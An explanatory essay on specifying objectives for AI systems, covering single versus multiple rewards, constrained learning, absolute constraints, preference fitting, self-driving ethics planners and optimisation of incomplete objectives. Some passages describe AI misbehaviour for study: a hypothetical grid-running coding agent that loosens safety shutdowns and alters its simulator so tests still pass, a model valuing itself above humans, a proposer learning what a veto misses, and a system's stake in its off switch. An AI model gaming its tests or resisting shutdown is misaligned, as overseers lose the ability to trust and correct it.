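Squaring the harms still gives every outcome one number, so the failure of the weighted sum does not mean that one number is too few. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They start from a person's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between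 gambles on histories. A single reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, in the senses explained earlier, and they must also satisfy:

- *independence*: if D is better than E, then a coin toss between D and A is better than a coin toss between E and A;
- *temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

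Apart from temporal γ-indifference, these are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. Several views from earlier sections violate one of them, so no single reward can represent those views exactly. A wisher who cannot rank D and E has incomplete preferences. The middle view, on which only injuries of comparable severity count against each other, violates transitivity. Diamond's preference for tossing a coin between two equally bad outcomes violates independence, and lexical priority for deaths violates continuity.

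Temporal γ-indifference matters because a reward arrives step by step. Suppose the objective penalises the square of the bystander's total harm, and the fire burns him twice, for 3 points each time. The first burn adds 9 to the penalty, and the second adds 27, raising it from 9 to 36. A reward that depends only on the latest event cannot treat these two burns differently. The usual solution is to let the reward also depend on his total harm so far.

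A *Markov reward* is a reward that depends only on the latest experience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. It also provides efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

### Keeping the harms separate

Vamplew and colleagues want AI systems to receive several rewards at once, such as one for the mother's safety, one for the bystander's and one for speed. They were replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who argued in 2021 that maximising one reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Silver and his co-authors treat problems with several objectives as special cases, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, in which the number of rewards is one.

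Under one proposal, a system first learns a set of policies that covers every way its overseers might want to trade the objectives against each other. Somebody then selects a policy, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result. If the wisher changes her partiality weight from 1 to 3, the system can switch to another policy it has already learned, whereas a system trained on a single combined reward would have to learn again.

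Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to explain. A system with one reward can report only that its action scored highest, but a system with several can show which harm it accepted and for what benefit. It can also detect unfamiliar trade-offs. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against product damage. The system could shut down or ask a person, although there may be no time if the parrot flies straight into the production line.

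Bowling and colleagues note that several rewards can express preferences that a single reward cannot, but only preferences that violate at least one of their conditions. That will not bother someone who already rejects the continuity condition. For most designers, the practical argument for separate rewards seems stronger. The engineers who train a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and separate rewards let other people see the trade-offs and decide them. But someone still has to choose a policy, and that choice sets an exchange rate between harms.

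### Limits on harm

The wisher could cap the bystander's harm instead of weighing it. In a *constrained decision process*, the optimiser maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit. For example, it might have to minimise harm to the mother while keeping the bystander's average harm at 7 points or less.

A common way to enforce the limit is to add a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, λ:

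loss = (mother's harm) + λ × (bystander's harm − 7)

After each round of training, λ rises if the bystander's harm was over the limit and falls, though never below zero, if it was under. Suppose λ changes by a tenth of the difference between the harm and the limit. It starts at 0, so the device protects the mother, and the bystander's harm is 3 points over the limit. After four rounds λ reaches 1.2 and the device switches to protecting the bystander. His harm is now 7 points under the limit, so λ drops to 0.5 and the device switches back.

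In the long run, the device protects the mother 70% of the time and the bystander 30% of the time. The bystander's harm averages 7 points, which is the limit, and the mother's averages 3. But in seven fires out of ten, he gets 10 points. Splitting the harm could keep him within the limit every time, but the device never does this because, for any fixed λ, the penalty just gives another weighted sum. To protect him in every fire, the wisher has to apply the limit to each fire rather than to the average.

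*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this method to language models. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learns to predict how helpful an answer is and another how harmful. Training then maximises predicted helpfulness while a multiplier keeps average predicted harm within a limit. As in the fires, the average can stay within the limit despite a dangerous answer to one request, because very safe answers to others offset it.

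A limit on expected harm can also reverse a preference in a way that no single reward could. In a direct choice between the two, splitting the harm beats protecting the mother, because protecting her breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin is tossed, and on heads the device protects the bystander whatever the wisher chooses, so the wisher's choice only takes effect on tails.

| On tails | Mother's average harm | Bystander's average harm |
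|---|---|---|
| Split the harm | 8 | 3 |
| Protect the mother | 5 | 5 |

Both options now respect the limit, and protecting the mother on tails is better for her, so the ranking reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constrained objectives can also violate continuity.

Once the average harm to the bystander is under the 7-point limit, λ falls to zero and the objective no longer rewards reducing that harm, even when the device could reduce it without making anything else worse. A designer can avoid this by giving this harm a small weight as well as a limit.

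### Absolute constraints

Some designers would rather forbid certain acts outright. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives four safety arguments for training AI systems with absolute constraints.

A constraint protects against mistakes in the objective. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that its creators want this. A constraint is also useful when the system is right about what has most value. Suppose the resources that make a hundred people happy could support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. A system that maximised well-being might replace humanity with them. Its designers could teach it the falsehood that humans are worth more, but an intelligent system might find evidence against this or draw other false conclusions from it. A duty not to kill doesn't depend on the system believing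 that humans are worth more.

Barrington also argues that constraints make learning safer, because a system that learns by experiment should not try some acts even once. Constraints could also help keep a system under human control, since it can have a duty not to interfere with its off switch even if it prefers to stay on.

These arguments are most convincing for acts that almost no one would want a machine to perform. In an ordinary rescue, where every route carries some risk of death, strict lexical priority has the problems described earlier. Barrington therefore has the system estimate how badly each option would violate its duties on average, round that estimate, and compare the options' other effects only if the rounded figures are equal.

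Suppose the device rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth. A 1% chance of killing one person is 0.01 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, but a 1% chance of killing a thousand people is 10 expected deaths, which still counts. A rule that ignored all chances below 2% would ignore both. Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If one route has a 30% chance of killing one person and another has a 30.1% chance but spares a hundred people large burns, both risks round to 0.3, so the device chooses the second route because it prevents the burns.

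The rule still jumps wherever the rounding changes, for example at 0.35. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a system has already taken some risk, to stop it from dividing a large risk into small ones. This again makes today's rescue depend on earlier ones.

His example of Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, gives a stranger result. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill her but save many other people. If any other chamber comes up, firing will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, Ronnie should fire, because of the people he might save. Yet if he knew which chamber was next, he should not fire in either case, because he would either certainly kill her or frighten her for nothing.

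Barrington defends this pattern by arguing that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone. That may answer the charge of irrationality, but Ronnie still has a reason not to look into the revolver, because looking would stop him from firing. A machine with the same rule might avoid finding out whether a rescue will kill someone.

To train such a system, a designer could punish it for taking an unacceptable risk, whatever the outcome. It would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. Alternatively, one part could propose actions to maximise reward while another vetoes those that are too risky. Barrington expects the first part to learn not to propose what the second will veto. It might equally learn which dangerous actions the second part fails to recognise, so the veto depends on an accurate description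 of the forbidden acts.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

If the wisher would rather not choose any numbers, a machine can try to infer them from her judgements. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a score to the replies. The standard tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians:

P(X judged better than Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

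Here r(X) and r(Y) are the scores. If they are equal, people split evenly. If r(X) is higher by 1.1, 75% prefer X, and if it is higher by 4.6, 99% do. The GBD researchers used the same method, with a differently shaped curve, to turn answers about who is healthier into positions on a line.

The method has the same weakness, because it measures agreement rather than severity. Suppose people compare only neighbouring outcomes for the mother: unhurt (A) with a small burn (B), a small burn with a large one (D), and a large burn with death (F). If 99% choose the milder outcome each time, the model spaces all four outcomes equally.

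| Outcome | Fitted score | Share of the loss from death | Disability weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unhurt | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B: small burn | −4.6 | 33% | 0.016 |
| D: large burn | −9.2 | 67% | 0.135 |
| F: death | −13.8 | 100% | 1 |

The scores put the outcomes in the right order, but the gaps between them are badly wrong. An optimiser that maximised the expected score would accept up to a one in three risk of the mother's death to spare her an itchy scar. If everyone chose the milder outcome, no finite gap would fit the answers perfectly, so the gap would depend on technical choices such as when training stops. Comparing more pairs helps only where people disagree, and almost everyone agrees that death is worse than a scar.

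Labels on gambles carry more information. If the wisher is indifferent between a certain large burn and a gamble with equal chances of death and no injury, the step from A to D is as large as the step from D to F. If she prefers the burn, the step from A to D is smaller. Bowling and colleagues use this kind of comparison to express the sizes of differences without first assigning numbers. A developer could ask people about risks as well as outcomes, although people find questions about small probabilities hard to answer.

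### Written principles

Developers also describe in words what a model should weigh. The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 for its Claude models lists factors such as how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented to it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also lists considerations without giving numerical rates.

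Such a list shows a reader what to consider but may not rank two outcomes. Suppose one rescue leaves the bystander with a burn that is agonising for months and then heals completely, while another leaves him with a mild scar for life. The burn is more severe but the scar is permanent, so two people could apply the list carefully and still disagree about which is worse. A model trained on the list will also have to favour one rescue, so training gives it relative weights for severity and reversibility that nobody wrote down, though researchers can try to measure them.

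Words handle exceptions better than a fixed rule does. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studies exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. A customer who drops a spoon can probably fetch another without queuing again, but a customer who wants a soda can't. Explicit rules fail in cases like the spoon because they are too general, and a system that learns from examples fails when an exception looks nothing like the examples.

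Awad and colleagues propose that people combine rules with reasoning about outcomes and about what others could agree to. They asked 407 people about cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Participants judged whether cutting was acceptable in each case, how much it would help the person cutting and delay the others, and what would happen if everyone could do the same.

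To represent this in a machine, they extend *conditional preference networks*, which store statements such as "red wine rather than white if the meal includes meat", all else being equal. The wisher could write "if the bystander has volunteered, a small burn to him rather than a large burn to my mother". Unlike a fixed bonus for consent, such a statement lets consent change how another harm counts. But the statements are only rankings, so they do not specify how much risk the device should accept.

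### Leaving the objective uncertain

An objective can also represent the wisher's doubts. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. His main examples come from population ethics, where philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that no ranking can satisfy together. A smaller example is the middle view's circular ranking, in which eight large burns are worse than one death, 68 small burns are worse than eight large burns, and one death is worse than 68 small burns.

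The wisher can leave some comparisons open, but Eckersley proves that she must leave at least two open to escape a circle like this. If she keeps the first two judgements, transitivity makes 68 small burns worse than a death, which contradicts the third.

Another option is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has a probability of a third or more of being broken. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, this minimum is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the circle gets longer but never reaches zero.

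A device with an uncertain objective still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley considers doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better action and asking for human supervision. If the device can assign probabilities, it could take the action most likely to be best when that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask. For example, if E has a 55% chance of being better than D, and D a 45% chance of being better than E, E leads by 10 percentage points. If the margin is 20 points, the device asks. In a fire, nobody may have time to answer, and waiting could kill the mother.

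Choosing the option most likely to be best also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose there is a 65% chance that D is worse than E by one point and a 35% chance that E is worse than D by thirty. The rule selects E, although E's expected loss is much larger. Weighting each possibility by the size of the difference would fix this only if the rival rankings share a scale, and Eckersley thinks attempts to combine ethical theories run into the exchange-rate problem again.

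Asking when unsure seems sensible where a person can respond in time, so it suits an adviser to a hospital better than the Outcome Pump. Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful system with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disable people who might get in its way.

### A planner for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of these methods because they spread risk among people many times a minute. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that combines weights, a limit and an order of priorities. They also released its code.

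At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk for anyone drops to a lower level, so the car overtakes a cyclist only if it can do so safely enough. The planner chooses the path with the lowest objective value in the highest level available. For valid paths, the objective includes risk, comfort and travel time. If no valid path exists, the objective includes only risk.

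Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with an uncertainty around each prediction, and the planner calculates the probability of a collision from that. The harm depends largely on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist crossing its path at 18 km/h, and the bicycle and rider together have a mass of 100 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by only 2.5 km/h, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist.

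A second formula converts this change into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs. They based the scale on the probability of at least a serious injury, and deliberately did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out age, sex and quality of life, in line with the ethics commissions. As a result, a crash certain to kill and one certain to cause a serious but survivable injury both score close to 1, so the planner cannot represent the wisher's preference for D over F.

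Four principles then determine the cost of each path's risks.

| Principle | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|
| Bayes | the average risk of all road users |
| Equality | the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Maximin | the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | a deduction for risk to people responsible for the danger |

Each principle has its own weight, except responsibility, which shares the weight of the Bayes principle. A person can be responsible because they broke traffic rules, drove a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision. The planner deducts part of a responsible person's risk, but never all of it, so it always gives some weight to a pedestrian who runs into the road.

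The equality principle can select the compromise that a weighted sum of individual harms would never select. As an example, the earlier points can represent risks to two road users, with only the Bayes and equality costs included and weighted equally.

| Risks to the two people | Average | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
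| 0 and 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The even split now beats both extremes, but it also beats the last row, in which one person is completely safe and the other has a risk of 5 instead of 6. The planner therefore rejects a path that would be safer for both people. This can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight, because adding risk to the safest person then lowers the weighted equality term by more than it raises the weighted Bayes term. In this example, an equality weight between a tenth and a half of the Bayes weight would favour the split over the two extremes without this fault.

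Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations only as an example, and they think society should agree on the real values. They ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with three planners: the ethical one, a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the car's risk similar to the selfish planner's and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

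The harm in the simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, except that the total harm to everyone outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch between risk and actual harm to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulations could not test the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

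### Later planners

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same Bayes, equality and maximin costs, but trains a car's policy on them by reinforcement learning. It treats all road users equally, with no deduction for responsibility.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that critics accused Geisslinger and colleagues of taking some ethical principles out of context, and warned that these principles can directly oppose each other. Tolksdorf and colleagues themselves object that the earlier planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know what the car will do next.

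Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of vehicles, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), the other road users' risk (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They tested these settings in 683 simulated scenarios at a junction, a merging lane and a motorway, with three levels of uncertainty about what other road users expect the car to do.

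Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. But the collective car was not always more cautious. It accelerated and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind.

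The altruistic setting had the worst overall results. Compared with the collective setting, it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer. A similar problem could arise if a wisher ignored harms to her own side, since even a small reduction in a stranger's risk would then justify any risk to her mother.

The collective setting minimises total risk, so the reduction in that total is less surprising. It adds up risks without a term for equality or for the worst-off person, so it could still leave one cyclist in serious danger if enough other people became slightly safer. The other vehicles again did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the three levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other road users predict what a self-driving car will do are still at an early stage.

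## Test the ranking before relying on it

Even a fully written-out objective can rank some outcomes in ways the wisher never intended. Five checks catch many of these mistakes. They are ordered from the most mechanical to the one that takes the most judgement.

1. An outcome that is worse for somebody and better for nobody always scores worse.
2. The judgements behind the score contain no cycles.
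3. When two people swap places, the score changes only for reasons the wisher intended.
4. Describing an outcome in different words doesn't change its score.
5. Extreme cases come out acceptably.

The sixteen combinations of injuries to the mother and the bystander make 120 pairs. In 84 of them, one outcome is at least as good for both people and better for at least one. The wisher can check all 84 with 24 comparisons, by making one person's injury one level worse at a time and confirming that the loss goes up. The scores in healthy years pass this test. The self-driving planner with a heavy weight on equality fails, because it gives two people risks of 6 and 6 when it could give them 0 and 5. She should also test gambles, because squaring the harms led to a certain burn for a man who was alone in danger and would have preferred the gamble.

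A score that assigns each outcome one number cannot produce a cycle, so the wisher should look for cycles in the pairwise judgements she started from. A cycle occurs when she judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Six outcomes make twenty groups of three. Someone answering at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of them, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are circular. If the wisher finds a cycle, she can give up the judgement she is least sure of. If she can't give up any of them, she may hold a view that no single score can represent.

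Swapping the two people shows a mistake in her points. She gave 40 points to a large burn for her mother, 60 to a large burn for the bystander, and 100 to her mother's death. With the GBD disability weight for the burn, the bystander's death came to 444 points, more than four times the score for her mother's death.

| Injury | Mother, points per year | Bystander, points per year | Implied partiality weight |
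|---|---|---|---|
| Large burn | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Death | 8.3 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

She weights her mother's burns almost three times as heavily as the bystander's but their deaths equally, which she surely didn't intend. This happens because she used her own disability weight of 0.4 for her mother's burn and the GBD study's 0.135 for the same burn to the bystander. If she uses 0.4 for both, the bystander's death counts for 150 points and the partiality weight is 2.8 throughout.

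Rewording can change a formula's output as well as a person's answer. Suppose the bystander has burns over 24% of his body. Entering them as one burn gives a long-term weight of 0.135, but entering them as two burns of 12% each gives a total of 0.032. The objective therefore has to add up the burned area before applying a weight. With people, the usual test is to describe the same result once as lives saved and once as lives lost. People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Won and colleagues describe a Brazilian study in which researchers asked burn patients what quality of life meant to them, and the patients mostly listed things that make it better or worse.

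A reasonable-looking formula tends to go wrong in extreme cases. Under the GBD weights, the bystander loses 0.80 healthy years from a burn over 19% of his body and 6.75 from one over 21%. An optimiser would give the mother a large burn, a loss of only 1.62 healthy years, to shrink his burn by two percentage points. A weight that rose gradually with the burned area would prevent this. The two-week blister counts as a loss of about 0.005 healthy years, or two days, so the objective would let somebody with one day to live die to spare somebody else a blister. The wisher could set a minimum loss for any death. She should then run the earlier checks again, because fixing one fault can cause another.

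### Changing the severity scale

A ranking can pass all five checks and still depend on a number that nobody knows well. In the rescue case, the weakest comparison is between C, the bystander's small burn, and D, the mother's large burn. The bystander would live with his injury for 50 years and the mother with hers for 12, so C is better only if the large burn's weight is more than 50/12, or about 4.2, times the small burn's.

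That ratio is 8.4 under the GBD weights. Under the INTEGRIS-burns weights, which come from patients' own reports, it is 2.7 for a burn covering less than 5% of the body. The table also shows the results when each weight applies only to the share of patients who have lasting disability. Spronk and colleagues report the GBD study's shares as 50% for smaller burns and 22% for larger ones.

| Scale and size of the small burn | Ratio of weights | C | D | Better outcome |
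|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBD, under 20% | 8.4 | 0.80 | 1.62 | C |
| GBD, with shares | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 | D |
| INTEGRIS-burns, under 5% | 2.7 | 2.30 | 1.46 | D |
| INTEGRIS-burns, under 5%, with shares | 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.57 | C |
| INTEGRIS-burns, 5–20% | 1.2 | 4.95 | 1.46 | D |
| INTEGRIS-burns, 5–20%, with shares | 1.9 | 1.24 | 0.57 | D |

The order reverses twice in the first four rows. Part of the disagreement comes from how "small" is defined, since the GBD study's smaller category covers both of the smaller groups in INTEGRIS-burns. Chance also matters, because the 95% confidence intervals in INTEGRIS-burns run from 0.026 to 0.067 for the smallest burns and from 0.092 to 0.152 for the largest. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.8, although both weights would have to be off in opposite directions to reach either end. Including the first two years of recovery raises C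 to 2.41 and D to 1.65 on the third row, so it doesn't settle the order.

The rows with shares are the least relevant to the wisher. Spronk and colleagues wanted the average loss across all patients, many of whom recover, but her small burn by definition leaves a scar that itches for life. Their long-term weights also seem to average over everyone who answered after two years, including people who had recovered. If so, multiplying by the share counts recovery twice, and the weights are too low for burns with lasting effects. If the recovered patients had lost nothing, the weights for patients with lasting disability would be about 0.23 and 0.31, which would make C 11.5 and D 3.8. E would be 15.6, worse than the mother's death.

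A careful specifier would first state how large the small burn is and where it is. If it covers 5–20% of the body, D is probably the better outcome. If it covers less than 5%, the two scales without shares average out at 1.55 for C and 1.54 for D, and she should treat the pair as a tie unless she has some other reason to choose. The other fourteen pairs keep their order in all six rows, so more research on those would be a poor use of her time. (This covers only the severity scale. D and E still depend on how much she favours her mother, and E and F on whether the bystander gets treatment.)

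### What an optimiser does to a harm left off the list

Varying the weights tests only the harms that have been given a weight. The original wish in the burning building example had no term for burns. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what strong optimisation does in such a case. In its model, a person cares about several attributes and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser's objective includes only some of these attributes.

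They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could still improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the state would not be final.

*Against Proxy Optimization* by Neth illustrates this with happiness and beauty, and the same numbers work for the fire. Let x be the mother's safety and y the bystander's. The wisher values x + y, and the available water and crew limit the possible outcomes to those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 for each person, a total of 6.64. Suppose the rescue starts with both at 3 and the objective contains only x.

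| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

The starting total was 6, so she loses in every row. In the lower rows, the optimiser makes the bystander far less safe to improve the mother's score by less than a tenth of a point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. However low a level of value we choose, optimisation eventually pushes total value below it if the minimum of an attribute missing from the objective is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind they study if and only if a condition called compactness is met. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world in any one direction for long enough always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The condition holds, for example, when each further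 unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss unless the minimum is low. If the rescue had started with both people at 2, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25, even with the bystander left out. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that limits how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives can do damage under such measures too. Leaving something out can also be harmless. If the mother's safety counted double and resources traded one for one, putting everything into her safety would be right anyway.

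Neth's first point matters a good deal for burns. The damage from leaving out one bystander has a limit, because he can't end up much worse than dead. But he could still die, and leaving out a crowd could lead to many deaths.

One remedy is to make the optimiser leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. If the bystander stays at 3, the mother can reach 3.58, for a total of 6.58, which is nearly the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to arrange when nobody knows what is missing from the list. They also consider letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees an improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A hospital could meet the speed requirement more easily than a fire crew.

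### When the list is complete but the rates are wrong

Adding the bystander to the objective helps little if his weight is far too small. In the same example, an objective that counts the mother's safety three times as much as his gives a total of 6.23, not far below the best. At a weighting of 19 to 1, with his minimum at 0, the optimiser makes the same choice as when the objective left him out.

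*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It considers objectives that include every attribute people care about and always rise when any attribute improves, but may trade attributes off at the wrong rates. Such an objective leads only to outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Some of those outcomes may be very bad, and for each one, some objective of this kind leads a strong optimiser to it. For example, a machine running a restaurant might have an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong rate, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. All these objectives pass the check that an outcome worse for somebody and better for nobody never wins, so passing that check is necessary but far from sufficient.

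Cross and colleagues also show why testing a random sample of outcomes offers little protection. They imagine a machine that controls two railway switches, with four possible outcomes. Its objective matches human values on three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. In the fire, an objective could match the wisher's scores on fifteen of the sixteen combinations and still give the top score to the one where both people die. She should therefore first check the outcomes her objective ranks highest, since an optimiser will try to produce them.

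Cross and colleagues say these proofs show that bad objectives exist, but not that they are likely, which would require knowing what kinds of objectives training tends to produce. One design they recommend is the *quantilizer*, which chooses among the better actions instead of always taking the best one, making a freak result less likely.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective needs before a very capable system can safely maximise it. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the shutdown thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This risks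 a huge blackout. A designer could patch this failure once she saw it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. That threshold lies somewhere between the value of letting an untrained system act, which mostly achieves nothing, and the much lower value of having a capable system pursue a random objective. To stay above it, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

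bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold, q is roughly the value of pursuing a random objective, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. Dividing by p accounts for the need for back-up plans. If the mother's ideal rescue is by the front stairs and the stairs have collapsed, the objective has to specify another good outcome, then another, until one is possible.

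With invented values of 0.5 for v and 0.01 for q, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures, suggesting that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that it might need millions or billions of back-ups. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem supports "impractically large" only if you already accept such estimates.

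It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a burned left arm is bad would not help the system judge a burned right arm. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that grouping may not reduce the number of back-ups, because if similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible, grouping them doesn't make success more likely.

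That is plausible for narrow groups but not for one as broad as "nobody is hurt". If the wisher cared only about the sixteen combinations of injuries, and a capable device had at most an even chance of achieving any given one, the bound would be under five bits. But she also cares about other things, such as whether the rescue blows up the street, so the bound for the whole wish could be enormous. This difference fits the idea that ranking a few injuries is a much smaller task than writing down everything that matters.

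The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes alone and that the designer fixes before the system learns about its surroundings, so it excludes rules about actions and objectives that people keep correcting. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to systems that stop learning once they are in use. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a system optimised weakly enough for some objective with very little information can still do better than an untrained one. This agrees with the readers of Yudkowsky's essay who thought a mild wish would be fairly safe.

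### Measuring a language model's trade-offs

A wisher who lets a language model rank the outcomes has no formula to inspect, so she has to infer its exchange rates from its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and pooled the answers.

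They then fitted a score to each description with a model like the one behind the GBD weights:

P(X preferred to Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Here μ is a description's average score and σ measures how much the score varies from one answer to the next. The GBD model gave every condition the same amount of random error, whereas this one lets it differ between descriptions. If the scores fit the answers well, the preferences are fairly coherent.

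In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three descriptions produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report troubling cases in which a model valued itself above humans. But the lack of cycles is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that always picked the shorter description would also have none.

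The same method can yield exchange rates between injuries. A researcher could include "ten strangers get small burns" and "one stranger gets a large burn" among the descriptions and vary the number of small burns until the two scores match. If they match at ten, the model treats one large burn and ten small ones as equally bad. As with human comparisons, though, the scores measure how consistently one option is chosen over another, not how much worse the rejected option is.

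Pooling the two orders can also hide a bias toward whichever option comes first. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time and the milder burn the other 20%. It chooses the milder burn every time when that burn is listed first, but only 20% of the time when it is listed second. The pooled rate is 60%, which looks like a weak preference. A model that chooses the milder burn 60% of the time in either order would get the same fitted scores, but the first model's answer in a real case would depend mostly on which option was listed first. The wisher should therefore look at the two orders separately before combining them.

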